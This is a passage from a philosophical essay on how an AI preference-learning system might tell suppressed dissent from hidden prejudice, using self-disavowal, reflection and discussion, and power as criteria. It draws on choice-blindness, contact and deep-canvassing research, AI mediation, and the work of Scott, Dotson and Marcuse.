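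Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), arguing that he acts well without knowing it. On this reading, Huck's time on the raft has taught him to see Jim as a person much like himself, which is a good moral reason to protect Jim, even though Huck can't recognise it as one. If Arpaly is right, a system designed to keep Huck's sympathy would have to recognise a good reason that Huck himself dismisses. It would then be judging the view on its merits, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

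Huck also shows that considered choices are not always more trustworthy than quick ones. He decides to report Jim after thinking it over, but lies on the spur of the moment to protect him.

Careful wording would let the test handle Huck's case later in the novel, though not in the canoe. Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him, then tears it up and declares, "All right, then, I'll go to hell". He still thinks that helping Jim is wrong, but he now wants to act on his desire to help. From then on, he would stand by his sympathy if a system asked which desire he wanted to act on, but reject it if asked which desire was right. Frankfurt's second-order volitions concern which desire a person wants to act on, so the test works better when it follows Frankfurt closely.

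### How people come to reject what they want

Coercion can lead people to reject a desire they would otherwise have accepted. One name for this is preference inversion. In preference falsification, as Kuran describes it, people misstate their wants to others. In preference inversion, they themselves also come to misunderstand or condemn those wants, because of pressure that exists only because people have such wants.

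Other apes also hide their desires under threat. A low-ranking male chimpanzee who is courting a female may cover his erection with his hand when a dominant male appears. People can also learn to feel ashamed of a desire even when nobody is watching. Some who learn as children that sex is dirty have trouble enjoying it after they marry, even though their religion now approves. Their disgust is sincere, but it is a poor guide to what they value because it persists when their own beliefs give them no reason for it.

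If this is right, a disavowal may be evidence of past threats. One possible warning sign is a rule that some people must break for the community to survive. A community that condemned all sexual desire would die out if everyone obeyed, whereas a rule against stealing works better the more people follow it. But this sign is absent in the gay man's case, because his town could survive if every gay person in it stayed single. It may be more useful to see whether accepting a norm helps people achieve their other goals or leaves them alternating between indulgence and shame.

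A child's appetite for sweets is a good reason not to trust a desire just because it came first. A child who wants to eat nothing else may resent the parents' rules as coercion, but many adults are glad that someone imposed such rules on them. Some adults who eat as many sweets as they like find they don't enjoy them much. Social pressure can pass on what earlier generations learned, and someone who accepts it may end up closer to what they would want with more experience.

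Defenders of the idea can reply that preferences should be compared with what people would want after reflection and without coercion, not with what they wanted first. Critics answer that nobody has ever lived without social pressure, so someone must choose which pressures to exclude. They also point out that calling a change an "inversion" assumes which preference was the right one. A person with conflicting long-term and short-term desires may have no single set of underlying preferences.

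### Counting only disavowal that nobody coerced

The obvious fix is to set a view aside only if its holder rejects it without having been coerced. Which views are set aside then depends on what counts as coercion.

| Definition of coercion | Gay man's shame | Regret about hostility to a minority |
|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence, punishment or dismissal | Counts as free if neighbours only ever showed disgust | Counts as coerced if it began with fear of losing a job |
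| Any social disapproval | Coerced | Coerced in most cases |
| Disapproval based on an unjust norm | Coerced, if the designer thinks the town's norm unjust | Free, if the designer thinks the norm against prejudice just |

Only the last definition reliably separates the two cases, because the designer has already decided which norm is legitimate. The definition based on threats is more neutral but gives the wrong answer for a man whose family gently taught him to feel ashamed. If any disapproval counts as coercion, almost no regret over prejudice counts as uncoerced, since few people learn to regret prejudice without seeing others disapprove of it.

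A system could instead ask whether people would still reject the feeling if nobody minded it. The gay man might say no, and the person with unwanted hostility might say yes, because they care about the people they feel hostile to. But someone who has thoroughly absorbed the town's opinion will also say yes, since he believes his desires are wrong and not merely unpopular.

Moving people to a different community would be a more realistic version of the same check. Many gay men who leave a hostile town for a tolerant city lose some of their shame. Someone who regrets their hostility to a minority might also lose that regret after a few years among people who share the hostility. A designer can treat the first change as liberation and the second as corruption only by preferring the city's norms to the second community's.

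The freedom to leave might be a less partisan standard. The Amish, a Christian group with strict rules about sex and much else, try to make sure that members consider leaving if they don't want to live by those rules. Someone who stays after a real chance to leave is more likely to have accepted the rules freely. This standard would discount the shame of a teenager who can't leave the hostile town, without judging the town's beliefs. But it would be hard to apply to prejudice, because norms against racism extend across whole countries and few people can practically escape them. The standard could therefore discount regret about racism more often than shame about sexuality.

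Looking at the reason for a disavowal doesn't avoid the problem either. The person who regrets their hostility thinks of the harm it could do to the minority, whereas the gay man may think only of his neighbours' disgust. But Huck is also thinking of harm to someone else when he reproaches himself for what he is doing to Jim's owner, who had never mistreated him. To dismiss his reason, a designer has to say that she had no right to own Jim. Most readers will readily agree, though Huck's whole society believed she did have that right.

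A system could also check whether a disavowal survives new information and open discussion, which is a test of procedure more than of self-disavowal.

### How well do people know what they stand by?

Even a free and sincere answer may be weak evidence, because people can defend choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers, much as labellers do. Each person judged 20 pairs and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the website showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch "choice blindness". People missed 91 per cent of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four.

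One participant preferred an answer explaining that Lucifer's title, the "morning star", comes from the planet Venus. The website then displayed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

Suppose that half of a system's records of people's choices are wrong, and that people always confirm a correct record. If they also confirm 91 per cent of the wrong ones, the chance that a confirmed record is correct is

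1 / (1 + 0.91) ≈ 0.52

Asking people to confirm their choices has raised the figure only from 50 to 52 per cent.

Hidden moral views are probably less fragile than this. The participants had only just read the texts and had little reason to care about most of them. In earlier research that Wu cites, people noticed between 33 and 50 per cent of switches involving their own moral attitudes. At those rates, by the same calculation, a confirmation would raise the chance to between 60 and 67 per cent. Somebody who has known his sexual orientation for twenty years is very unlikely to change his mind about it because of a website.

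Some people may also have noticed more than they admitted. Wu counted a switch as detected only if the participant explicitly objected to it, but 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness at some point, including in a questionnaire afterwards. Some who raised no objection gave explanations that referred to the answer they had originally chosen. Wu argues that this makes little difference to a developer, who receives the same wrong record whether a labeller is unaware of the error or too polite to mention it.

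The finding also concerns which answer people chose, not whether they approved of wanting it. But the two are related, because people usually endorse a preference by giving reasons, and people in the experiment readily gave reasons for preferences they did not have. Wu also cites experiments in which reversing people's recorded political attitudes changed how they intended to vote. A system that wrongly told people they had disowned a view might therefore cause them to disown it.

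A designer could reduce these errors by asking about the same view several times over some weeks, in different words, without reminding people of their earlier answers. This would filter out rejections that were careless or came from a passing mood, but the gay man who has felt ashamed since childhood would probably still reject his desires every time.

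## Sorting by procedure: what survives information and discussion

The gay man in the hostile town might stop rejecting his desires if he met other gay men and heard someone challenge what his neighbours say about them. A designer could therefore ask what people would think of their hidden views under better conditions, rather than what they think of them now. On this test, a hidden view deserves weight if its holder would keep it after learning the relevant facts, meeting the people it concerns and answering objections. The designer can use this test without deciding which views should survive it, but has to describe what a fair hearing involves.

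### Informed desires and extrapolated wishes

Philosophers have used this idea to define what is good for a person. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means repeatedly and vividly thinking about the relevant facts. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), asks what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual self to want. His example is a dehydrated traveller who craves milk but would want himself to choose clear fluids if he understood his condition.

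Brandt thought that many irrational desires come from false beliefs or from generalising from untypical examples, so one might expect prejudice to fade. Someone who dislikes a minority because one of its members robbed them should dislike it less after thinking often about how few of its members rob anyone. But a citizen who opposes a war because of accurate reports of civilian deaths should find that further facts support their opinion.

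But thinking vividly about true facts can make people worse. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard suggests that an honest official who dwelt on what a bribe could buy might start to want one. Similarly, reading only about crimes committed by members of a minority could deepen a reader's dislike of that minority.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together, and then act where those wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. But the diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B.

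In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing. If Fred's hatred lessened, he would be horrified by his decision, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as something Fred wants. This conclusion relies partly on Fred's own rejection of hatred as a reason to kill and partly on the AI's prediction of how he would develop.

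The AI would not settle disagreements by simple majority, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. That would help a small group of committed dissenters, but it could also help committed bigots.

Yudkowsky admits that prejudice might not fade. If only a fifth of humanity cared about fairness, the other four fifths could vote to exclude them, which he calls "a real possibility". He still refuses to build in a bill of rights, because that would impose the programmers' morality on everyone else. At most, he would let someone inspect the predicted outcome and switch the system off.

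That person would find it hard to know when to do so. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. An inspector might therefore mistake moral progress for a malfunction. As Kazeev and Phan object, nobody can yet run the full procedure, but researchers have tested parts of it by having people meet and talk.

### Does prejudice fade when people meet?

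The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice, particularly when people meet as equals, cooperate towards a common goal and have the authorities' support. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*, combined 515 studies and found that people with more contact were typically less prejudiced. The average correlation was −0.21, so contact accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Allport's conditions were not essential to this relationship.

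Most of those studies were surveys, and only 5 per cent were experiments, so tolerant people may have sought more contact. Pettigrew and Tropp checked for this and did not think it explained their result. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, were more cautious. They found only 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 of a standard deviation, but the larger studies tended to find smaller effects, which often means that small studies with disappointing results have gone unpublished. None of the experiments tested interracial contact among people over 25.

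*Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) is a wider review of 418 experiments on all kinds of methods. The 28 that involved face-to-face contact had an average effect of 0.28. The average effect on racial and ethnic prejudice was only 0.10, small enough that it could be due to chance.

Contact can also change how people behave without changing what they think. In one of the experiments that Paluck and colleagues most admire, Salma Mousa added Muslim players to some teams in a Christian football league in Iraq. Months later, Christians from the mixed teams were more likely to train with Muslims, but their stated attitudes had not measurably changed. The procedural test, applied literally, would give those attitudes weight because they survived contact, even though the people who held them now treated Muslims better.

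### Persuasion on the doorstep

Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested something closer to the whole procedure. Campaigners in Miami knocked on voters' doors to discuss a new law protecting transgender people from discrimination. They asked for the voter's opinion and showed a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked about a time when others had judged the voter for being different, and encouraged the voter to see a parallel with transgender people's lives. The conversation took about ten minutes. Voters in a comparison group talked about recycling instead.

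From the two groups, 501 people came to the door. The researchers then sent them surveys that appeared unrelated to the visit, so they had less reason to say what the campaigners wanted to hear. Those who had discussed transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them on a scale of such feelings. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The change lasted at least three months, and campaigners who were not transgender also produced it.

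Support for the law differed between the groups only after the researchers defined "transgender" in the survey. They then showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups but remained higher among those who had talked about transgender people.

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three further experiments, with 6,869 voters, that tested which parts of the conversation mattered. The table compares all four experiments. Effects are in standard deviations and include people who answered the door but soon ended the conversation.

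| Subject and setting | Who told stories | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, at the door (2016) | Voter, campaigner and people on video | 0.16 |
| Unauthorised immigrants, at the door | Voter and campaigner | 0.08 |
| Unauthorised immigrants, at the door | Nobody: facts and arguments only | 0.02 (could be chance) |
| Transgender people, at the door | Voter, campaigner and people on video | 0.08 |
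| Transgender people, at the door | People on video only | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, by phone | Voter and campaigner | 0.04 |

An effect of 0.08 would move an average person from the 50th percentile of tolerance to about the 53rd. In the immigration experiment, the conversation with stories raised the share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported from 29 to 33 per cent.

These results are awkward for Brandt because facts and arguments alone had no detectable effect. Stories worked when the campaigner also listened without judging. In later experiments, reported in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) tested three uses of stories separately and found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. But a listener who changes their mind about immigrants because of one moving story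 may be generalising from an untypical example, as might someone who turns against immigrants after hearing from a person whose brother was killed by one. This is one of the mistakes Brandt wanted reflection to correct.

The experiments also test only half of the prediction, because they measure whether prejudice shrinks but not whether sound dissent survives the same treatment. It might not, since similar conversations can change opinions on ordinary policy questions. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports that such conversations increased support for jailing fewer people, whether or not the campaigners discussed racism. The Democrat who opposes police cuts might well change their mind after one. The test would then give no weight to their original opinion, although nobody had shown it to be prejudiced or mistaken.

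### When discussion makes people more extreme

Discussion among people who agree tends to strengthen their beliefs. The psychologists David Myers and George Bishop asked groups of white Americans whether white racism was responsible for the conditions Black people faced in American cities. After discussion, groups inclined towards prejudice became more likely to say no, and groups with little prejudice became more likely to say yes.

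David Schkade and colleagues found the same pattern in a mock-jury study of about 3,000 people. Each person privately rated how severely a defendant deserved punishment, from 0 to 8, then joined a group of six that had to agree on a rating. Groups whose members had favoured a light punishment usually agreed on a rating below the median of their private ratings, while those whose members had favoured a severe one usually agreed on a rating above it.

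This happens partly because people hear more arguments for the view most of the group already holds. If five members of a group each know two arguments against a minority and the sixth knows two in its favour, everyone hears ten arguments against the minority and two for it. People also shift towards the group's opinion to protect their reputations, and become more confident when others agree with them. Only hearing the arguments teaches them anything about the subject, and even those arguments are a lopsided sample.

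Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, are designed to avoid these problems. The organisers invite a random sample of the public, give everyone balanced briefing material, and assign people to mixed groups with trained moderators. Participants can question experts from opposing sides. They don't have to reach a verdict, and they fill in private questionnaires before and after the event.

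In 2019, 523 American voters took part in a deliberative poll that covered immigration. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to enter legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. A 2007 deliberative poll in Bulgaria on the Roma minority also moved opinion towards integrated schools. These changes are much larger than those seen after doorstep conversations, but participants knew that the organisers were studying the effect of discussion, and some may have given the answers they thought were expected. Some people might also have favoured the American proposal because they cared about the law, in which case dropping it reflected a new view on policy rather than a loss of prejudice.

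The make-up of the group and the need to agree therefore strongly influence which way people move. It also matters whether people from different groups are on the same side. In a cricket league in India, sharing a team with men of other castes generally improved relations, while playing against them had mixed effects. In Nigeria, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren offered computer classes to young Christian and Muslim men. Those in mixed classes discriminated less than those in single-religion classes, but Paluck, Green and Green note that this was because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination.

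The gay man could talk to five disapproving neighbours or to five gay men from a tolerant city, and both would count as "discussion" unless the designer specified who should take part.

### Reflection and mediation by AI

AI systems can now hold such conversations very cheaply. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues assigned 1,108 Americans to talk to an AI about either immigration or smartphones. The conversation about immigration reduced prejudice by 0.12 of a standard deviation. Five weeks later, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale. As in door-to-door canvassing, telling people facts did not predict a change of attitude. The best predictor was a sequence in which the AI asked about the person's experience of immigration, the person said they had none, and the AI told them an immigrant's story.

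Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* that software could have a large impact over social media even if each conversation had only a fraction of the effect of one on a doorstep. The same would be true if a government used it to talk its citizens out of opposing a war.

Other systems use conversation to learn a person's values. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built one that creates a separate reward model for each user. In their main experiment, 21 people watched software agents gather apples and judged whether one of them was behaving respectfully. The system worked in four steps:

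1. The user commented on a few varied examples of the agent's behaviour.
2. A language model guessed which features the user cared about and suggested others to consider.
3. The user responded, and then judged the example about which the system was least certain.
4. A language model used the whole conversation to predict the user's judgments of new examples.

The predictions were 68 per cent accurate, compared with 59 per cent for a similar system without the reflective dialogue. A conventional model trained on everyone's judgments together scored 48 per cent, no better than chance, because people's ideas of respect differed so much. Conventional models did better in a second experiment, in which nine people judged whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. With 30 examples from each person, they reached 79 per cent, while the reflective system reached 65 per cent with far fewer examples.

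A separate model for each person protects a stigmatised minority opinion from being outvoted, provided that its holder trusts the system enough to express it. This protects prejudice equally well, because the system never has users meet anyone affected by their views. Several participants also changed their definition of respect after the system suggested features they had not considered, so it may have created some preferences as well as revealing existing ones, as Armstrong warned.

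In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an AI mediator they designed. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used a voting rule to choose one. Members criticised it, and the AI revised it. In tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators more often than not, and their opinions tended to converge. The successful statements included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position.

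An openly held minority opinion could do well under this system, but a stigmatised one is at a disadvantage because the mediator can't include an opinion that nobody dares to write down. Even if the gay man told the mediator what he thought, a statement his neighbours could accept might ask people to be polite to homosexuals while still describing homosexuality as a misfortune. Most of the group might be satisfied with that, but it would compromise his equality to accommodate their contempt.

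### Pressure, eloquence and the choice of company

A view's survival is good evidence that it is dissent only if the procedure removes much more prejudice than dissent. Suppose a system starts with 50 hidden prejudices and 50 pieces of hidden dissent. If discussion removes 10 per cent of the prejudices and 2 per cent of the dissent, 45 prejudices and 49 pieces of dissent remain. The chance that a surviving view is dissent rises only from 50 to 52 per cent. A more powerful procedure could separate the two better, but it would also put more pressure on dissenters.

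Brandt tried to exclude such pressure by requiring that people reflect on facts without the influence of prestige, reward or punishment. Real conversations rarely meet that standard. A citizen who stops opposing a war after several talks with a patient official may have learned something, or may only have grown tired of resisting. Gentle methods make it harder to tell which. Kalla and Broockman explain that their campaigners wanted voters to draw the intended conclusion themselves and say it aloud, so that it would feel like their own. They also say their theory does not depend on what the stories are about, so an official could use the same technique to defend the war.

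Requiring people to answer objections also favours those who are good at arguing. A degree in theology would help the employee who disapproves of a gay manager defend that view, whether it came from faith or contempt. Huckleberry Finn would fail, because he could not answer the argument that Jim belonged to someone else. Discussion may also favour settled views over tentative ones. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that making a choice changes people's preferences most when those preferences are weak or uncertain. If discussion has a similar effect, a lifelong hatred could survive it better than a reasonable doubt that someone has only begun to consider.

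Designers also influence the result when they choose what people learn. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a medical treatment that people like more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the two figures contain the same information. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers can't avoid this kind of influence, since "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

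Yudkowsky hopes that people with opposing values could still agree on a procedure. In one thought experiment, cautious al-Qaeda programmers accept a plan to extrapolate everyone's wishes because they expect wiser people would all embrace Islam. Yudkowsky could accept the same plan while expecting a very different result. People can agree in this way as long as the procedure remains abstract, but a working system needs particular facts and people. To test the Democrat's opposition to police cuts, a designer could introduce them to a family that burglars have robbed twice, or to a man whom police officers have beaten. The issue affects both the family and the man, and meeting them would probably push the Democrat in opposite directions.

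## Sorting by power: who is silencing whom

A designer choosing whom the Democrat should meet might favour whichever person has less power. The designer could also sort hidden views directly by who is silencing whom. Strong people who silence weak ones often suppress dissent that others have reason to hear, but social pressure protects the weak when it silences people who would otherwise dominate them. A system using this criterion would learn what tenants are afraid to say about their landlord and set aside what the landlord is afraid to say about the tenants.

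The criterion works well in the case of the gay man in the hostile town. His neighbours have caused both his silence and his shame, so a system could learn his desires and disregard his rejection of them. The designer would only have to notice that his neighbours can hurt him far more than he can hurt them, without deciding whether the town's norm is just.

### What people say behind the backs of the powerful

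In *Domination and the arts of resistance* (1990), the political scientist James C. Scott studied people under severe domination, such as slaves and serfs. The philosopher Daniel Little explains in *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) that Scott's "public transcript" is how subordinates and rulers deal with each other openly, and a "hidden transcript" is what people say where the other side can't observe them. Slaves who flattered their master to his face could voice anger and ridicule in their own quarters. Scott thought scholars had often mistaken a performance for a belief, and he disagreed with some Marxists who had argued that dominated people come to share their rulers' values.

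Scott's *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* draws on fieldwork in Malaysia to show how much resistance a government can miss. Rice farmers there owed the authorities an Islamic tithe of a tenth of their harvest. Some never registered their land, and others handed over spoiled rice mixed with stones. In a local sample, the state received less than a fifth of what the law required, yet nobody rioted or signed a petition.

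Scott points out that most of the farmers who complained of unfairness still gave voluntary tithe gifts to poor relatives, neighbours and religious teachers, whereas not one sack of the official tithe had come back to help the village poor. This suggests that their complaints were not just an excuse for keeping their rice. A designer could similarly check whether people who object to a burden accept a comparable one that they consider fair.

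Rulers have hidden transcripts too, which Scott describes as private talk about the aims and methods of their rule that they can't openly admit to. Massoumi and Morgan (2024) observe that Scott concentrated on the powerless and call for more research on what the powerful say in private. Since both the powerful and the powerless have something to hide, secrecy alone doesn't show that a person is oppressed.

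One reason to listen to the weak first is that they have fewer other ways to be heard. Scott notes that the middle and upper classes in a democracy can lobby, campaign and hire lawyers, while for much of history peasants had only quiet evasion or rebellion. The weak may also know things that would protect others. The novelist Ann Leckie (2013) describes warnings to avoid particular men, which had long circulated only in private.

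### Testimony cut to fit the listener

Anonymity may not be enough to get a person with little power to speak. Kristie Dotson's *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011) argues that listeners can silence members of oppressed groups through ignorance. The Feminist Wire quotes Dotson's definitions of two ways this happens. In testimonial quieting, an audience fails to recognise the speaker as someone who knows anything. In testimonial smothering, speakers limit their testimony to what the audience has shown it can understand.

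In one of Dotson's examples, a white woman in a library asked Cassandra Byers Harvin, a Black writer, what she was working on. Harvin said it was about raising Black sons. The woman asked how that was any different from raising white sons. Harvin pretended to be short of time and ended the conversation.

Dotson also discusses Black women who keep quiet about domestic violence because they expect listeners to treat it as proof that Black men are violent. Their testimony would be true and important, but a list experiment might not draw it out, because the method would hide who was speaking without making the audience less likely to misuse the answer.

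People outside oppressed groups also hold back part of what they think. A Democrat who opposes cutting police budgets but expects friends to hear that as racism may say only that the budget needs more study. Dotson's account concerns people who speak from oppressed positions, so a designer who wanted to apply it would first have to decide who is oppressed.

### Marcuse's case for unequal tolerance

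The philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1965), in *Repressive Tolerance*, drew a much more radical conclusion from inequalities of power. He argued that equal tolerance in an unequal society helps whoever already dominates it, because the established order has shaped how people judge arguments. If a magazine printed one favourable and one critical report on the FBI, he expected the favourable one to win because readers already thought well of the FBI. He believed they would need information slanted the other way to think freely.

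Marcuse therefore wanted to tolerate movements from the Left but not from the Right, in speech as well as action. He would have silenced groups that promoted aggression or racial and religious discrimination, and also those that opposed extending social security and medical care. His main historical argument was that if democracies had withdrawn tolerance when the future Nazi leaders began to campaign, the world would have had a chance of avoiding Auschwitz. He accepted that only extreme danger could justify such measures, but thought the danger had become permanent.

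He made exceptions for conversation, academic discussion, science and private religion. So the researcher could raise the unpopular claim at a seminar, and the employee could keep a religious conviction about sexual conduct, though perhaps not campaign for it.

Marcuse thought people could distinguish progressive from regressive movements rationally, by working out which would reduce cruelty, misery and suppression. Everyone who had learned to think independently would be qualified to judge, but he expected few such people in a society as indoctrinated as his own. In a 1968 postscript, he admitted that the proposal presupposed the goal it was supposed to achieve.

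That admission makes the proposal hard to defend as a principled criterion. Price, in *Free Speech Democracy and Repressive Tolerance*, objects from the left that Marcuse's intolerance extends far beyond fascists. A critic in Merion West argues that the media and educational institutions now largely favour the left. If so, Marcuse's reasoning about power could be used to restrict the movements he wanted to protect. Marcuse might answer that wealth matters more than the opinions of journalists and professors, but the dispute would then be about how to measure power.

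### What a system would have to measure

To apply the criterion without relying on party labels, a system would need data on who punishes the speaker, how severely, and who gains from the silence.

In the tweet experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues, more people punished support for deportation than opposition to defunding the police. But each audience member could withhold the same amount, a $1 bonus, so the experiments measured disapproval and not power. In ordinary life, one critic may be the speaker's employer and another a stranger.

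Severity can matter more than the number of critics. A citizen with a 2 per cent chance of a five-year prison sentence for opposing a war faces an expected loss of

0.02 × 5 × 365 ≈ 37 days in prison

The Democrat may be far more likely to provoke a backlash and still have much less to fear. Cochrane's *The Arts of Resistance* quotes Scott's observation that "the more menacing the power, the thicker the mask". But a designer can't infer the threat from how much people conceal. In the American list experiments, people hid their unease about a gay manager at least as much as they hid their own sexuality.

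People's reports of being silenced don't show who lacks power either. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 62 per cent of Americans agreed that the political climate stopped them from saying things they believed because others might find those things offensive.

To find out who benefits when people stay silent, a designer has to predict what would change if they spoke. The table gives plausible answers for the six cases.

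| Case | Who punishes | What speaking could cost | Who gains from the silence | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay man in a hostile town | Neighbours | Safety, work, family | People who want to keep the town's norm | Learns his desires |
| Citizen who opposes a war | The state | Freedom | The government | Learns the opposition |
| Employee who disapproves of a gay manager | Colleagues, perhaps the company | Reputation, perhaps a job | The manager and other gay staff | Unclear |
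| Democrat who opposes police cuts | Friends and other liberals | Friendships, reputation | Campaigners for the cuts, and perhaps people whom the police mistreat | Unclear |
| Researcher with an unpopular claim | Colleagues | Career | Researchers with rival views, and perhaps the group the claim is about | Unclear |
| Person who wishes they felt no hostility to a minority | People around them, and their own conscience | Reputation, self-respect | The minority | Sets the hostility aside |

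The employee's case is unclear because it involves three parties. The company has more power than the employee, and the manager also outranks them, which are reasons to hear the complaint. But if the employee is heterosexual, they belong to a group that has usually had more power than gay people, which is a reason to set the complaint aside. The criterion doesn't determine which of these relationships should count.

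### Strong in one place and weak in another

A student from the gay man's town might share the contempt for gay people that is dominant there. The student can express it at home but keeps quiet at a university where most people find it disgraceful. A system that measured power locally would treat the same opinion as oppressive when the student is at home and as suppressed dissent when the student is at university.

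Scott noticed that when a government announces land reform, landowners who dominate their villages may disguise their holdings or bribe officials, much as peasants evade taxes. He was willing to call this everyday resistance too, because the landowners were weaker than the state.

As a colonial policeman in Burma, George Orwell had power over the local people but also felt pressure from them. As *The Elephant in the Rule* explains, he shot an elephant against his own wishes because he feared that the watching crowd would laugh at him. In *Shooting an Elephant*, he recalls privately regarding British rule as a tyranny while also imagining the joy of driving a bayonet into a Buddhist priest. He calls such feelings normal by-products of imperialism, which officials would admit to off duty. A system that classified Orwell only as a member of the ruling group would discard his criticism of the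 empire along with his hatred of the priest.

A defender could reply that the system should compare the people involved in each view instead of giving anyone a fixed rank. Orwell was weaker than the empire he criticised and stronger than the priest he hated, so the system would learn the criticism and set aside the hatred. For the student, the system could consider where its answer will take effect. If a landlord in the town asks for help choosing tenants, the system would treat contempt for gay people as the dominant view, even if the student has to hide it at university. But a chatbot often doesn't know where its answers will take effect.

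Comparing individuals also helps when members of weak groups despise people who are weaker still. Scott distinguishes between a poor peasant who takes from a landlord and one who secretly harvests a poor neighbour's grain, because the second survives at the neighbour's expense. In California in the 1870s, the Workingmen's Party attacked railway owners and demanded the expulsion of Chinese immigrants. A system could learn the party members' grievance against the owners without learning their hostility to the Chinese. The comparison is much harder when neither side is clearly weaker, as when a poor Black man despises gay people and a poor white gay man despises Black people.

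### When a few people silence many

Bursztyn and colleagues argue that a vocal minority can silence a majority by attacking the credibility of an argument or linking it to a stigmatised position. For example, campaigners might get a speaker disinvited from a campus or persuade people that a newspaper is disreputable. Fewer people will then come across the argument by chance, so citing it will no longer provide social cover.

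Suppose that one colleague in ten would report a certain remark, and that a single report could end a career. Someone who makes the remark to 20 colleagues chosen at random has a

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

or 88 per cent chance that at least one of them would report it. Nine tenths of the staff might agree with the remark or not mind it, and still say nothing themselves.

So the larger group isn't always the stronger one. But power has to mean more than the ability to punish speech, for example by ending someone's career. Otherwise, everyone who keeps quiet out of fear is weaker than the people they fear, including a landlord who hides contempt for tenants because they might organise a rent strike. The system would then have a reason to learn every view that people hide out of fear, and the criterion would no longer separate suppressed dissent from suppressed prejudice.

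To avoid this, a designer needs a measure of power that doesn't depend on who is keeping quiet, such as wealth, legal rights or control of the government. These measures can give conflicting results. A gay man in the hostile town could own half its shops and still be afraid to hold his partner's hand.

### Does the criterion sort views or silences?

A view isn't true just because powerful people silence it. Marcuse himself wrote that heresy "is no token of truth". But a false hidden belief can still be worth hearing for what it reveals about the people who hold it. In the summer of 1789, many French peasants believed a false rumour that brigands were coming to destroy their crops, and some thought aristocrats had sent them. A system eliciting the peasants' views would have been wrong to conclude that the brigands existed, but it could have learned how deeply the peasants distrusted their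 landlords.

Private talk among the weak can also be insincere. MacIver (2020), in *Truth and the Ghost Library*, notes Scott's warning that a hidden transcript doesn't necessarily reveal anyone's true self, because subordinate groups also put social pressure on their members. English poachers, for instance, depended on neighbours not to give evidence against them, so a labourer who thought poaching was wrong would have had reason to hide that opinion from other labourers. MacIver still thinks people tend to be more sincere in more private company, and lists the audiences Scott imagined for a slave, from a harsh master to close friends and immediate family.

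Knowing who silenced someone is therefore more useful for finding missing opinions than for judging those opinions. A developer who learns that tenants fear their landlord has reason to offer the tenants more anonymity and to distrust data in which they all seem content. But the tenants' complaints might still be mistaken, or express contempt for the migrants next door.

The criterion does exclude the views of speakers who would dominate someone weaker, but this largely repeats the harm test. The friar Girolamo Savonarola was the most influential man in Florence in 1495, and urged the city to burn men for sodomy. In 1498 the authorities hanged him and burned his body, and his followers had to be careful about what they said. Marcuse notes that Mill listed Savonarola among history's persecuted heretics, although Savonarola would have burned Fra Dolcino, who is on the same list. After 1498,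 there was a reason to hear Savonarola's followers, because powerful people had silenced them. The reason not to act on their views about sodomy was the harm this would do to other people, which was the same as in 1495.

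## Can prejudice be told from principle in the same answer?

A landlord's complaint about tenants may express contempt or a fair grievance, and knowing who has more power doesn't settle which it is. The other criteria have the same problem. A designer who excludes malice has to recognise it, and one who relies on self-disavowal has to know whether a person's regret is sincere. The harm test depends least on motives, but a company checking whether staff have rated a gay manager fairly still needs to know why the ratings are low.

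Researchers in the United States have argued for more than fifty years about how to identify the motives behind white Americans' opposition to policies intended to help Black Americans. Some attribute much of this opposition to racial prejudice, and others to conservative principles such as self-reliance and limited government.

### The symbolic racism scale

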